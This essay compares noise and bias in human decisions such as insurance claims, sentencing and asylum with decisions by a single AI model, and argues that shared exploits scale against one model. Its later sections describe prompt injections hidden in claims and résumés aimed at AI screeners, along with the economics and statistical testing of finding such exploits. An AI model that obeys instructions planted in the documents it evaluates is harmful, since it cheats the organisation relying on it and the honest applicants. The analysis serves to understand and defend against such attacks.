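# Replacing many human decision-makers with one AI model: less noise, shared exploits

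## Noise, bias and what changes when one model decides

Insurers, banks, courts, employers and scientific journals decide large numbers of similar cases, and most have divided the work among many people, who often disagree. Two claims adjusters who read the same file will often put different values on it, so what a claimant receives depends partly on which adjuster handles the claim. Researchers call this variation noise. An organisation can remove much of it by giving every case to one AI model, which applies the same rule each time. But the rule's weaknesses are also present in every case, so someone who finds a way to fool the model once may be able to fool it many times. Researchers have only begun to measure the facts about people and models that determine how often this happens and when the harm outweighs the benefit of consistency.

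Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims for minor damage to homes. It can divide them among a large staff of adjusters, each of whom reads a few claims and sets a payment, or it can have one model read all 1,000. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every claim is truly worth $1,000, meaning that an adjuster with perfect information and unlimited time would pay exactly that.

### Two kinds of error

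Bias is the average error in one direction across a set of judgments. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same or equivalent cases. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the difference with teams of friends at a shooting arcade, where each friend fires one shot from a shared rifle. A biased team's shots land together to one side of the bull's-eye, so an onlooker could guess where the next one will land. A noisy team's shots land all over the target. A team can also be both biased and noisy.

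Bias gets most of the attention. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said this is because people can recognise bias in a single decision and name its cause, as when an employer turns down a woman because she is a woman. Noise is a statistical property of a set of judgments, so nobody can look at one payment of $1,240 and say that noise produced it.

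Noise is still easier to measure than bias. The insurer can give several adjusters the same realistic file, ask each for a dollar figure and look at the spread. It doesn't need to know what the claim is really worth, as it would to measure bias. Kahneman calls this a noise audit. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes one at an insurance company that found a median difference of 43 per cent between adjusters' payouts on identical claims.

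The definition includes the word "unwanted" because people sometimes want judgments to differ. Kahneman applied the term mainly to organisations that want consistent judgments, and pointed out that nobody wants all film reviewers to agree. An insurer wants its adjusters to be consistent, so differences between them count as noise. One question about replacing them with an AI model is whether some of those differences help the insurer in ways it has never had reason to notice.

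### The error equation

The standard way to measure overall error is to square each individual error and average the squares, a method that Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, a summary of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, traces to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. Squaring makes large mistakes count for more: an error of $300 weighs nine times as much as an error of $100. The result, the mean squared error, splits into two parts. Write the error on any one claim as b + n, where b is the bias and n is whatever is left over on that claim. Its square is b² + 2bn + n². Since b is already the average error, n averages out to zero, and the middle term drops out of the average. That leaves

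mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise stands for the standard deviation of the judgments, the usual measure of how far they spread around their own average.

In an illustrative example, the adjusters are right on average, so their bias is zero, but their valuations have a standard deviation of $300. Their mean squared error is 0² + 300² = 90,000. The model values every claim at $1,100, which gives it no noise and a bias of $100. Its mean squared error is 100² + 0² = 10,000, a ninth of the adjusters'. If the adjusters' errors follow a bell curve, about three in four of their valuations miss by more than $100, so the model is also closer to the truth on most individual claims.

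That is the basic case for replacing people with a model. Sunstein (2022) makes a version of it for government agencies in *Governing by Algorithm?*, arguing that algorithms remove noise and may reduce bias, though they can also perpetuate discrimination already present in their inputs. The equation applies only where a true value exists, such as the cost of a repair, which someone can more or less check afterwards. There is no such value for the right length of a prison sentence, and Hai-Jew quotes the book's warning that the equation does not cover evaluative judgments of that sort, even though people can still measure how much they vary.

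### From one claim to a thousand

The comparison changes when the insurer adds up what it has paid. The adjusters overpay some claims and underpay others, and if their errors are independent, they tend to offset one another. The variances of independent errors add, so the total over 1,000 claims has a variance of 1,000 × 90,000, or 90 million, and a standard deviation of about $9,500. The model overpays every claim by $100, so its errors add up to $100,000.

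| | Many adjusters | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Standard deviation | $300 | $0 |
| Mean squared error per claim | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Typical error in the total | about $9,500, either way | $100,000 too much |

On 1,000 claims with a true total of $1 million, the adjusters' total will typically be off by about 1 per cent and the model's by 10 per cent. Over N claims, the adjusters' total has a standard deviation of $300 × √N, while the model's total is off by $100 × N. The two are equal at nine claims, and beyond that the model's error is larger. At 1,000 claims, a model with a bias of only $9.50 per claim would do as badly on the total as adjusters whose individual valuations have a standard deviation of $300.

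Noise does harm even when the errors average out. Kahneman and colleagues write, in a passage that Hai-Jew quotes, that different errors "add up; they do not cancel out", and this is right about the damage each mistake does. If one policyholder receives $700 for $1,000 worth of damage and a neighbour with the same damage receives $1,300, the errors cancel in the insurer's total payments, but the first policyholder is still $300 short. In underwriting, where the insurer sets the price of a policy, the errors do not cancel even in the total. strategy+business counts both the business lost through excessive quotes and the losses on underpriced contracts as costs of noise.

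The figure of $9,500 is also too favorable to the adjusters, since it assumes that they are right on average and that their errors are independent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, call independence implausible for human decision-makers, who share a culture, systematic biases and much of the same information. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overestimate attractive candidates. The insurer's adjusters might all work from the same outdated list of repair prices. Even a weak correlation between their errors makes the total much less accurate. If the errors on any two claims have a correlation of r, the variance of the total is 90 million × (1 + 999r). At r = 0.11 the standard deviation reaches about $100,000, and the adjusters lose their whole advantage.

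The example is also unfavorable to the model, because a constant error of $100 is about the easiest kind to remove. The insurer can check some payments against the actual cost of repairs, find the pattern and subtract $100 from every payment. This correction works as long as the error stays constant. Hedden and Raghavan make a related point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate if outcomes trace back to a single algorithm's ranking.

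### What an adversary changes

An exploit is a manipulation that improves the verdict on a case without improving the thing the verdict should measure. Examples include a doctored photograph of a ceiling, an inflated invoice, and wording that makes a weak claim read as a strong one. If the decision-maker is a language model, the exploit can be a prompt injection, which is text placed in the claim document so that the model follows it instead of its task. Gaming is the broader habit of working to raise a score instead of the quality the score stands for.

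O'Hanlon (2026), in *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused*, reports that the British insurer Aviva stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025, as fraudsters increasingly used AI-generated images and documents. This is evidence that insurers face many attempts to deceive them, but it doesn't show whether people or models are easier to deceive.

An adversary can widen the gap between the two arrangements by choosing the direction of the shared error. A better model than the one above might overpay by $200 when a claim includes an itemised invoice and underpay by $200 when it has only photographs. If half the claims are of each kind, the total is exactly right, and the mean squared error is 40,000, still less than half the adjusters'. But suppose claimants learn that invoices raise payments, and 250 of those who would have sent only photographs add a fabricated invoice.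 The model then overpays on 750 claims and underpays on 250, so the total is $100,000 too high. The model has not changed, but its errors cancelled only because the two kinds of claim were equally common, and claimants can change that mix.

They also push it only upward, since people forge invoices to be paid more. The earlier remedy doesn't help much. A flat deduction of $100 would bring the total back to $1 million, but the honest claimants who sent only photographs would then get $700 each, and the forgers would still gain. The insurer has to find and fix the particular weakness, while claimants go on looking for others. How hard attackers look will depend on how much a weakness is worth to them.

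Two measures of how far an exploit spreads are its reach, the share of cases on which it works, and its transfer rate, the chance that it works on a second decision-maker after working on a first. The two are nearly equal when a large staff of adjusters handles a few files each, because a forged invoice that fooled one adjuster will mostly be seen by others on later claims. With a single model, there is no other decision-maker to transfer to, and the exploit's reach depends on how consistently the model responds to the same trick in different files.

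### Monoculture and polyculture

Computer scientists call the general situation monoculture, a term from farming, where a field planted with one crop can fail all at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term for many decision-makers who rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) extends it to reliance on the same or similar datasets or models. Here, monoculture means that the same model, or very similar models, make many decisions of one kind, and polyculture means that models or people that differ from one another make them.

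On these definitions, an insurer that uses one model for all its claims has an internal monoculture. If its competitors license the same model, the monoculture covers the market, and an exploit found at one company is likely to work at the others. The staff of adjusters is a polyculture to the extent that they differ. An insurer could also create a polyculture with software by sending each claim to one of several models chosen at random, which is called random routing. Combining the outputs of several models into one decision makes an ensemble, which Hedden and Raghavan class as a sophisticated monoculture because a single combined rule decides every claim.

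Most of the literature on monoculture concerns harms that need no attacker. One is outcome homogenization, in which different institutions give the same people the same verdict more often than they would if they decided independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that a shared algorithm can also lower the overall quality of decisions, even when it is more accurate for each user alone. Hedden and Raghavan, who defend monoculture against several of its critics, say they had heard the worry about gaming in conversation but had not seen it in the literature.

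### Two claims to test

The worry combines the claim that noise in human decisions protects an institution against exploits with the claim that a single model removes this protection. Either claim could be true without the other.

Variation among adjusters does not by itself protect against exploits. If a forged invoice adds $400 to every adjuster's valuation, it earns the forger $400 on average, however widely the valuations vary. The book *Noise* distinguishes differences in how generous adjusters are overall from pattern noise, which is differences in how they react to particular cases. Only pattern noise could weaken an exploit, because a trick that works on one adjuster might fail on the next. People also share weaknesses, as the hiring managers show. If nearly every adjuster trusts an official-looking letterhead, a forged one works as well on a staff whose valuations vary as on one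 whose valuations agree.

Hedden and Raghavan find considerations on both sides of the second claim. In their model of strategic effort, gaming one measure greatly raises the score on that measure but no others, while real improvement raises every score modestly. Gaming is therefore most rewarding when there is only one evaluation. But they argue that varying the evaluations does not remove the incentive, because a job applicant can pick one firm and concentrate on beating its algorithm. This objection is weaker for the insurer, because claimants usually cannot choose their adjuster. A stronger reason for doubt in the insurer's case is that a model may respond to a trick in one file and ignore the same trick in another, so an exploit would work in well under 100 per cent of files.

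The effect on security can therefore differ from one exploit to the next, and an insurer could measure it by comparing how often an exploit succeeds against its adjusters and against the model. If a forged invoice gets past 80 per cent of adjusters and works on 85 per cent of the files the model reads, replacing the staff barely increases the insurer's exposure to that forgery. If it gets past only 5 per cent of adjusters, the replacement makes it succeed seventeen times as often.

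## How much human judgments vary, and how much of it a model removes

An insurer needs to know how differently its adjusters treat the same file before it can judge what a model would change. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) describes how to measure this with a noise audit. The insurer chooses a unit in which any member might receive a given file and managers would expect much the same answer from each. Specialists write realistic cases, the unit's members judge them independently, and the organisers measure how much the judgments vary.

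Kahneman ran the best-known audit of this kind while consulting for a large insurance company. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, he says he asked the company's executives beforehand how much two random underwriters would differ, and they expected about 10 per cent. strategy+business puts the median difference at 55 per cent for underwriters, compared with the 43 per cent already mentioned for claims adjusters. Insurance Thought Leadership's *our big problem noise* illustrates the underwriters' figure with quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, where the $7,200 difference is 55 per cent of their average.

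This suggests that the adjusters in the earlier example, whose valuations of a $1,000 claim had a standard deviation of $300, were fairly consistent. If valuations follow a bell curve, a median difference of 43 per cent between two adjusters implies a standard deviation of about $450, which would more than double their mean squared error. But the audit covered only one company, and other insurers may be more consistent.

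### Level, pattern and occasion noise

An audit can also show where the spread comes from. Suppose two adjusters each value a fire claim and a flood claim, both truly worth $1,000.

| | Fire claim | Flood claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster A | $1,300 | $1,100 | $1,200 |
| Adjuster B | $700 | $900 | $800 |

Adjuster A averages $200 above the midpoint, and B averages $200 below it. Kahneman and colleagues call such differences between people's averages level noise. But A is especially generous about fire, and B is especially strict about it. After subtracting their averages, A and B are still $100 off in opposite directions on each claim, which is pattern noise. The total variance is the sum of the two squares, 200² + 100² = 50,000. This equals the average of the variances on the fire claim (90,000) and the flood claim (10,000).

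If A reread the fire claim a month later and valued it at $1,200, the change would be occasion noise, the part of pattern noise that does not last. To measure occasion noise, researchers must give people the same case twice without their recognising it. Kahneman and colleagues cite radiologists who give different diagnoses of the same image on different days, and doctors who prescribe more opioids in the afternoon.

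In the studies examined for *Noise*, the stable part of pattern noise was generally the largest of the three. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, notes that critics have faulted the book for statistical inaccuracies and for leaving out earlier scholarship. If the finding is right, it gives some support to the hope that a varied staff resists exploits, since pattern noise is the only kind of noise that could weaken an exploit. But adjusters who disagree about fire and flood may still all trust the same forged invoice, and to find out, an insurer would have to include some forgeries in its audit along with the honest files.

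### Sentencing, asylum and bail

Much of the evidence on noise comes from courts, partly because the stakes are high and partly because courts keep records. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) was in effect a noise audit of the American federal bench. In late 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal district judges and showed each of them the same 16 hypothetical cases, each consisting of seven facts about the offence and the offender. One case described a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no criminal record, who had followed the lead of others, pleaded guilty and taken less than $1,000 in a robbery that left a victim seriously injured. The judges could impose any combination of prison, supervision and fine.

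Every judge saw the same facts, so Clancy and colleagues attributed to the judges any variation that the facts did not explain. They thought this probably understated the full disparity, because their analysis left out changes in a single judge's sentences over time. But a real case file contains far more than seven facts, and judges might disagree less if they knew more. Clancy and colleagues doubted this, citing research in which sentencing and parole decisions depended on no more than about five factors.

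Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary by two of the book's authors, describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing*, by TRAC, a research group that collects government records, covers over 370,000 real cases from fiscal years 2007 to 2011. TRAC found that judges in the same district often gave very different typical sentences for similar cases.

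Researchers can measure noise in real decisions without showing anyone the same case twice, as long as cases are assigned to decision-makers at random. TRAC explains why, using American asylum courts. If a court assigns cases at random and each judge hears enough of them, all its judges will receive about the same mix of strong and weak claims, so large differences in their denial rates must come from something other than the merits.

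In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag examined 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, Colombian asylum applicants' chances of success ranged from 5 per cent with one judge to 88 per cent with another. Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that were more than 1.5 times the court's average or less than half of it. Decisions also varied among the officials who first consider many claims. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68 per cent.

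TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* found that large differences between judges persisted in 223,469 decisions from 2016 to 2021. A later update, carried by Punjab Outlook as *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, found the widest range in San Francisco, where one judge denied 1.3 per cent of claims and another denied 91.6 per cent.

Ranges like these depend on the judges with the highest and lowest grant rates, so they tend to be wider in courts with more judges. Grant rates also don't capture much of the pattern noise, because two judges who each grant asylum in half of their cases have the same rate even if they would have granted it to entirely different people.

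Bail decisions can be checked for accuracy as well as consistency, because researchers can see whether released defendants return to court. Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues built an algorithm that used the information available to judges at bail hearings, such as the current charge and criminal history. Sunstein reports in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023) that by following the algorithm, courts could jail the same share of defendants and reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or keep crime at its current level and jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people. These are estimates, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But some of the judges' mistakes can be observed directly. They released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 62.7 per cent of those released were rearrested.

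Only part of this gain comes from removing noise. Sunstein also points to judges' bias of giving the current charge too much weight, which makes them too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. Judges also differ in strictness, and the strictest do not reserve their extra strictness for the most dangerous defendants. If they did, they could prevent as much crime as they do now while jailing only 48.2 per cent as many defendants.

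### Why a rule can beat the person it copies

The bail study compared judges with an algorithm designed to predict what defendants would do. A rule can also outperform a person when it has learned only from that person's own decisions. In a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2021) identifies using such simple rules, inferred from what human judges are trying to do, as one of the book's main recommendations.

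Suppose an adjuster generally pays $200 plus $40 per square metre of damaged ceiling, but pays more or less than this on individual claims, perhaps after sleeping badly or handling a run of more serious claims. A line fitted to several hundred of these payments will have values close to the $200 and the $40, because the deviations average out. The resulting rule gives the amount the adjuster would have paid on an average day.

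Each of the adjuster's payments can be written as J = M + e, where M is the rule's figure and e is the departure from it. If e is unrelated to the true cost of the damage, it scatters the payments without making them more informative. The correlation between the adjuster's payments and the true costs then equals the rule's correlation with the true costs multiplied by the correlation between J and M. If the rule's figures correlate at 0.6 with the true costs and 0.8 with the adjuster's payments, the adjuster's payments correlate at only 0.48 with the true costs, and using the rule instead raises that to 0.6.

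The argument fails when the departures contain knowledge. An adjuster who pays less than usual may have noticed that the ceiling stain was years old, which a rule based on square metres cannot account for. In the lecture on Blog of the APA, Sunstein lists such local knowledge among the things algorithms may lack, and adds that even superior algorithms are usually not spectacularly superior. According to *Noise*, though, simple formulas consistently outperform human judges, which suggests that the departures usually contain more noise than knowledge.

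A copied rule also keeps the adjuster's bias. If the adjuster tends to overpay claims with an itemised invoice, and the statistician includes invoices among the variables, the rule will overpay those claims too.

### Consistent bias and clear rules

Sunstein values consistency for more than its effect on accuracy, because an agency without noise treats like cases alike. A statistical formula also uses no mental shortcuts, so it can counteract cognitive biases such as the judges' overreaction to the current charge. In The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein recommends weighing the benefits of algorithms against their costs to decide where to use them.

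The main reply is that a consistent system can be consistently unfair. Discrimination can enter through the outcome an algorithm predicts as well as through its inputs. If police have patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily, its crime records will be longer, and an algorithm trained on those records may direct still more patrols there. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein concede in *Noise* that algorithms "could be more reliably biased than human judges" because they have no noise. When many people decide, an applicant from a disfavoured group may at least meet a sympathetic one, a chance that a single biased algorithm removes. Kahneman and his co-authors answer that an organisation can test an algorithm for discrimination far more easily than it can examine a person's mind. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Hedden and Raghavan similarly call greater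 consistency "certainly achievable" but note that many people doubt whether algorithms will reduce bias.

Kahneman and colleagues consider several other objections to reducing noise. It can cost too much, as it would if a school had five teachers grade every essay. It can also replace scattered errors with worse ones. They recall an airline's chess program whose lowest level put the opponent's king in check whenever it could, which made it perfectly consistent and easy for beginners to beat. Some people want an individual hearing even if it makes the outcome less predictable. Firm rules can preserve outdated values, and employees may resent losing their discretion. Kahneman and colleagues usually reply that these objections apply to particular methods and are reasons to look for better ones. But they accept that, once an organisation has weighed the drawbacks, the best level of noise may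 be above zero.

One objection they discuss resembles the worry about exploits. When rules are clear, people can do the same harm while staying just outside them. If tax law were completely predictable, clever taxpayers would find ways around it, and specialists disagree about whether some vagueness is worth keeping for this reason. A company that lists every forbidden act will end up tolerating bad behaviour missing from the list, whereas simply forbidding "wrongdoing" would let it punish that behaviour but make punishments inconsistent.

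Kahneman and colleagues agree that the risk of evasion is real in some circumstances, and that it may justify a different way of reducing noise, such as averaging several people's judgments, or even tolerating some noise. But where there would be little evasion and there is a lot of noise, they favour reducing the noise. They are less persuaded by the related idea that unpredictable punishment deters people. A 50 per cent chance of a $5,000 fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $2,500, so it deters more only if potential offenders dislike risk. An employer who wants more deterrence could raise the penalty instead.

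Comparing the amounts of evasion and noise is sensible, but noise is easier to measure in advance. An insurer can measure it this month by auditing its adjusters. How people will try to evade a new system can't be observed until they have had time to study it, and evasion may grow as they share what they learn. The objection also concerns written rules, whose limits anyone can read. A claimant facing a language model usually has to find its weak points by trial and error, which may slow evasion.

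### Language models have noise too

In *Noise*, Kahneman and colleagues call algorithms the only approach that can eliminate noise completely. This is true of a formula that always gives the same output for the same inputs. But a language model normally chooses each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so it can reach different verdicts on the same file.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, measured how large this variation can be on a difficult task. In an earlier project, 164 teams of finance researchers had each tested the same six hypotheses on the same 720 million trades in futures on a European share index. The hypotheses concerned changes over time, such as whether the market had become more efficient. Huang and colleagues gave the same instructions to an AI agent based on GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's state-of-the-art reasoning model, and collected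 results from 158 runs. The agent wrote the analysis code, which they ran on their own computers because the data were confidential.

The table compares the spread of the estimates, in percentage points of change per year. The middle 80 per cent is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the middle half is the distance between the 25th and 75th.

| Quantity tested for change | Middle 80%: human teams | Middle 80%: AI runs | Middle half: human teams | Middle half: AI runs |
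|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 27.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Realised bid-ask spread | 28.4 | 25.7 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | 3.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Clients' realised spread | 27.1 | 16.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 2.5 | 120.2 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 248.5 | 11.5 | 21.4 | 4.5 |

The middle 80 per cent of estimates covered a narrower range for the AI runs than for the human teams on five of the six questions. The reduction ranged from about 10 per cent for the bid-ask spread to 97 per cent for clients' share of volume. The middle half of the AI estimates was narrower on only three questions, so much of the model's advantage came from giving fewer extreme answers. On clients' use of market orders, the middle 80 per cent of the AI estimates was 48 times as wide as the human teams'. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the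 estimates using a standard list of analytical choices, the width of the AI's middle half on that question fell to zero, so the original spread probably came from details of the code that the list did not cover.

The AI runs were generally more consistent because they kept making the same choices. Most estimated a trend by fitting a straight line to the raw figures, while the human teams divided more evenly among several methods. The runs also rarely removed outliers or excluded the opening and closing minutes of trading, though a fair number of human teams did. On most of the more complex questions, these choices made the model's typical answer differ from the human teams'. The model's answer isn't necessarily wrong, since nobody knows the true values, and Huang and colleagues say that some of the human choices were debatable. GPT-5.2 may have seen the published human study in training,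 but it failed to complete passages from the study accurately, and any influence would probably have made its methods more like the human teams'.

The spread among the 164 teams also contains different kinds of noise from the spread among the 158 AI runs. The human spread includes lasting differences between teams. The AI runs all came from one fixed version of one model given the same instructions, so their spread is all occasion noise, as if a single adjuster had valued the same claim 158 times. Replacing a staff of adjusters with one model can therefore remove all their level noise and stable pattern noise and still leave inconsistent valuations. Valuing a damaged ceiling takes far fewer steps than a financial study, so the insurer's model may vary much less, but the insurer can only find out how much by auditing its own files.

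Such an audit could also cover changes to the model or prompt. Huang and colleagues found that three other OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, chose broadly similar methods to GPT-5.2, which suggests that an upgrade does not always change much. They did not compare different wordings of the prompt. If an insurer changes its model or prompt, it may pay similar claims differently before and after the change, even if each version is perfectly consistent. The insurer can check for this by running the same old claims through both versions before it switches.

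If the model's valuations vary too much from run to run, the insurer can have it value each claim several times and pay the average. Averaging nine independent runs would cut the standard deviation by two-thirds but would not change any bias, such as a tendency to overpay claims that come with a forged invoice.

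## Why an exploit is worth more against one model than against many people

If a model overpays claims that come with a forged invoice, that weakness is worth money to anyone who discovers it. How much it is worth depends on how many claims they can use it on. Suppose an attacker controls all 1,000 claims in the earlier example. The attacker's profit is then

gain = number of cases × reach × value per case − cost of the search

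where the search includes everything the attacker spends on finding the exploit and checking that it works. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

| | One model | Many adjusters |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reach | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Value per successful claim | $500 | $500 |
| Takings | $450,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost of the search | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain | $350,000 | −$75,000 |

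The search is profitable only against the model. With these costs, it is profitable whenever the reach is above 0.2, so the result depends on the reach being above 0.2 for the model and below 0.2 for the adjusters. A forgery that fooled 80 per cent of adjusters would earn the attacker $300,000 from them too. If the search cost only $10,000, the exploit would be profitable against both, though it would earn $440,000 from the model and $15,000 from the adjusters.

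The attacker's profit also depends on the number of claims. The attacker recovers the $100,000 after 223 claims against the model, at an average of $450 per claim. It would take 4,000 claims to recover it against the adjusters, at $25 per claim. If the insurer noticed the exploit and fixed the model within the first 200 claims, the attacker would lose money.

Few people have 1,000 claims to file. A policyholder with one claim can expect to gain at most $450 from the exploit, and so wouldn't spend $100,000 looking for it. The search makes sense for someone who can spread its cost over many claims, such as a fraud ring or a seller of ready-made documents. Once the exploit leaks, though, others can use it without paying for the search.

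This has happened with job applications. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that online videos and free templates show applicants how to hide instructions to AI screeners in their résumés. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés and found hidden prompts in 2,030, or about 1 per cent. They consider this a lower bound, although their detector's precision was 86 per cent, so some of the flagged résumés probably contained no hidden prompt. According to Kingery, the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The researchers did not test whether the hidden text worked, for ethical reasons. Because the trick is free, applicants may try it even if it has only a small chance of success, and some may not have known that their template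 contained it.

The formula leaves out the cost of failure. At a reach of 0.05, the attacker fails on 950 of the 1,000 claims. If each failure costs the attacker an average of $50 in investigations and refused claims, the failures cost $47,500, more than the $25,000 the attacker takes, even if the exploit was free. Against the model, the 100 failures cost $5,000. Low reach can protect an insurer even from exploits that everyone knows about, as long as failed attempts have consequences for the attacker.

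It also treats the value per case as fixed, which is wrong where people compete. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which self-promotional text injected into résumés improved applicants' rankings when few applicants used it and their qualifications were similar. When many used it, the benefit collapsed. Applicants in the same ranking can't all move up. Insurance claimants don't compete, so one forged invoice doesn't reduce the value of another until the insurer becomes suspicious. Multiplying by the number of cases is therefore more realistic for insurance claims than for job applications.

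### Cheaper searches

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same equation for cyberattacks. It defines the value of an attack as the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and developing the exploit. The number of people affected corresponds to the number of cases times the reach.

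Their equation explains why criminals concentrate on widely used software. Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users takes less effort than finding one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. So the smaller program is usually not worth attacking, even though its defences are weaker. A staff of adjusters with different weaknesses is partly protected in the same way, because each weakness exposes only a small share of the claims.

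Language models could weaken this protection by making searches cheaper. Carlini and colleagues found that models could already discover simple vulnerabilities in software with few users, which human attackers would have ignored as unprofitable. Suppose the insurer has 20 adjusters who handle 50 claims each, and each adjuster has one weakness that none of the others share and that can be exploited every time. An exploit for one adjuster then has a reach of 0.05 across the staff and earns 50 × $500 = $25,000. If a search costs $100,000, no exploit is worth finding, but if it costs $5,000, the attacker can find all 20 for $100,000 and take up to $500,000.

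The attacker would still need to know which adjuster will read each claim, or else put all 20 tricks into every claim, which would make the claims look very odd. Variety therefore still offers some protection when searches are cheap. But that protection depends partly on the price of a search, which is falling. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues judged their attacks still too expensive to be profitable, but noted that the price of a given level of language-model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. Models have improved a great deal since then.

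An exploit also doesn't have to work every time to be valuable. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10 per cent of attempts fail because the attacker's model reported a vulnerability that doesn't exist, the attack loses only about 10 per cent of its value. An exploit that worked on just half the files read by the insurer's model would still take $250,000 from 1,000 claims, two and a half times the cost of the original search.

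### How noise hides an exploit

How hard it is to find an exploit depends partly on how noisy the decisions are. An attacker can test whether a phrase raises payments by filing some claims with it and similar claims without it, then comparing the average payments. If valuations of similar claims vary a lot, a difference between the averages may just be luck.

Statisticians have a standard way to work out how many trials such a comparison needs. Let d be the true gain from the phrase and s the standard deviation of the judgments. With n claims in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of s × √(2/n). Suppose the attacker accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect where none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For this, d must be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the difference, which gives

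n = 2 × 2.8² × s²/d² ≈ 15.7 × s²/d²

If a trick raises a score by 0.2 and the judgments have a standard deviation of 1, the attacker needs about 392 trials in each group to detect the gain. If the standard deviation is 0.1, about 4 are enough, or a few more if the attacker must also estimate how noisy the judgments are. Cutting the standard deviation to a tenth therefore cuts the number of trials to about a hundredth. The same trial counts apply to a trick worth $60 against the insurer, if the adjusters' valuations have a standard deviation of $300 and the model's have a standard deviation of $30.

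Noise hides small gains much better than large ones. If a forged invoice added $400 to every adjuster's valuation, the attacker could detect the effect after about nine claims in each group, even with a standard deviation of $300. But a large gain is hard to detect if the trick works on few adjusters. A trick that adds $500 and works on only 5 per cent of adjusters raises the average payment by $25. The attacker would need well over 2,000 claims in each group to detect that, and the insurer in the example receives only 1,000 claims in all.

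The insurer's efforts to reduce noise can help the attacker. If the insurer paid the average of nine independent valuations of each claim, the attacker would need a ninth as many trials.

Attackers don't always have to experiment. They can guess that an official letterhead will impress people, or learn from someone who has worked for the insurer. A company that coaches thousands of clients can also pool their results and detect gains that no single client could see. Another reason models may be easier to test than people is that trials can be private. If the insurer uses a commercial model, an attacker may be able to buy access to it and try out claims there, while every trial on an adjuster requires a real claim.

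### When gaming beats improvement

Some people seek a better verdict without looking for an exploit. A job applicant, for example, can spend an evening stuffing keywords into a résumé or learning something useful for the job. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models this choice as a person dividing a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the scores those actions produce and combines them into a verdict.

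Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. Each unit of effort adds 3 to the test score if spent cheating on the test, 3 to the homework score if spent copying answers, and 2 to both scores if spent studying. (The full model also allows for diminishing returns, which these rates leave out.) If only the test counts, cheating is the better use of effort. If test and homework count equally, studying is better, because a unit of studying adds 2 to the grade and a unit of cheating adds 1.5. Studying does at least as well as cheating or copying whenever the test's share of the grade is between one-third and two-thirds.

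Kleinberg and Raghavan explain the result by asking how much dishonest effort could replace one unit of studying. Two-thirds of a unit of cheating gives the same test score, and two-thirds of a unit of copying gives the same homework score. Together that is one and a third units, which is more effort than studying takes. If cheating and copying each added 5 instead of 3, only 0.8 units of dishonest effort could replace a unit of studying, and no choice of weights would persuade the student to spend all their effort on studying. They also prove that if any grading rule that never penalises higher scores can produce the desired pattern of effort, some weighted sum of the scores can too.

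This is the model behind Hedden and Raghavan's point that gaming is most worthwhile against a single evaluation. But their original version has one evaluator who combines several scores, and it doesn't compare one evaluator with many, so it supports the narrower conclusion that gaming is easier when there are fewer separate things to fake. A single model that checks each invoice against the photographs and local repair prices could be harder to game than ten adjusters who look only at the invoice.

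A prompt injection gets around those extra checks. In the classroom, each dishonest action raises only one score, but a hidden instruction that makes a language model approve a claim changes the whole verdict, whatever the invoice and the photographs show. It is like a form of cheating that adds 3 to both of the student's scores. The student could then replace a unit of studying with two-thirds of a unit of cheating, and no weighting of the scores would prevent it.

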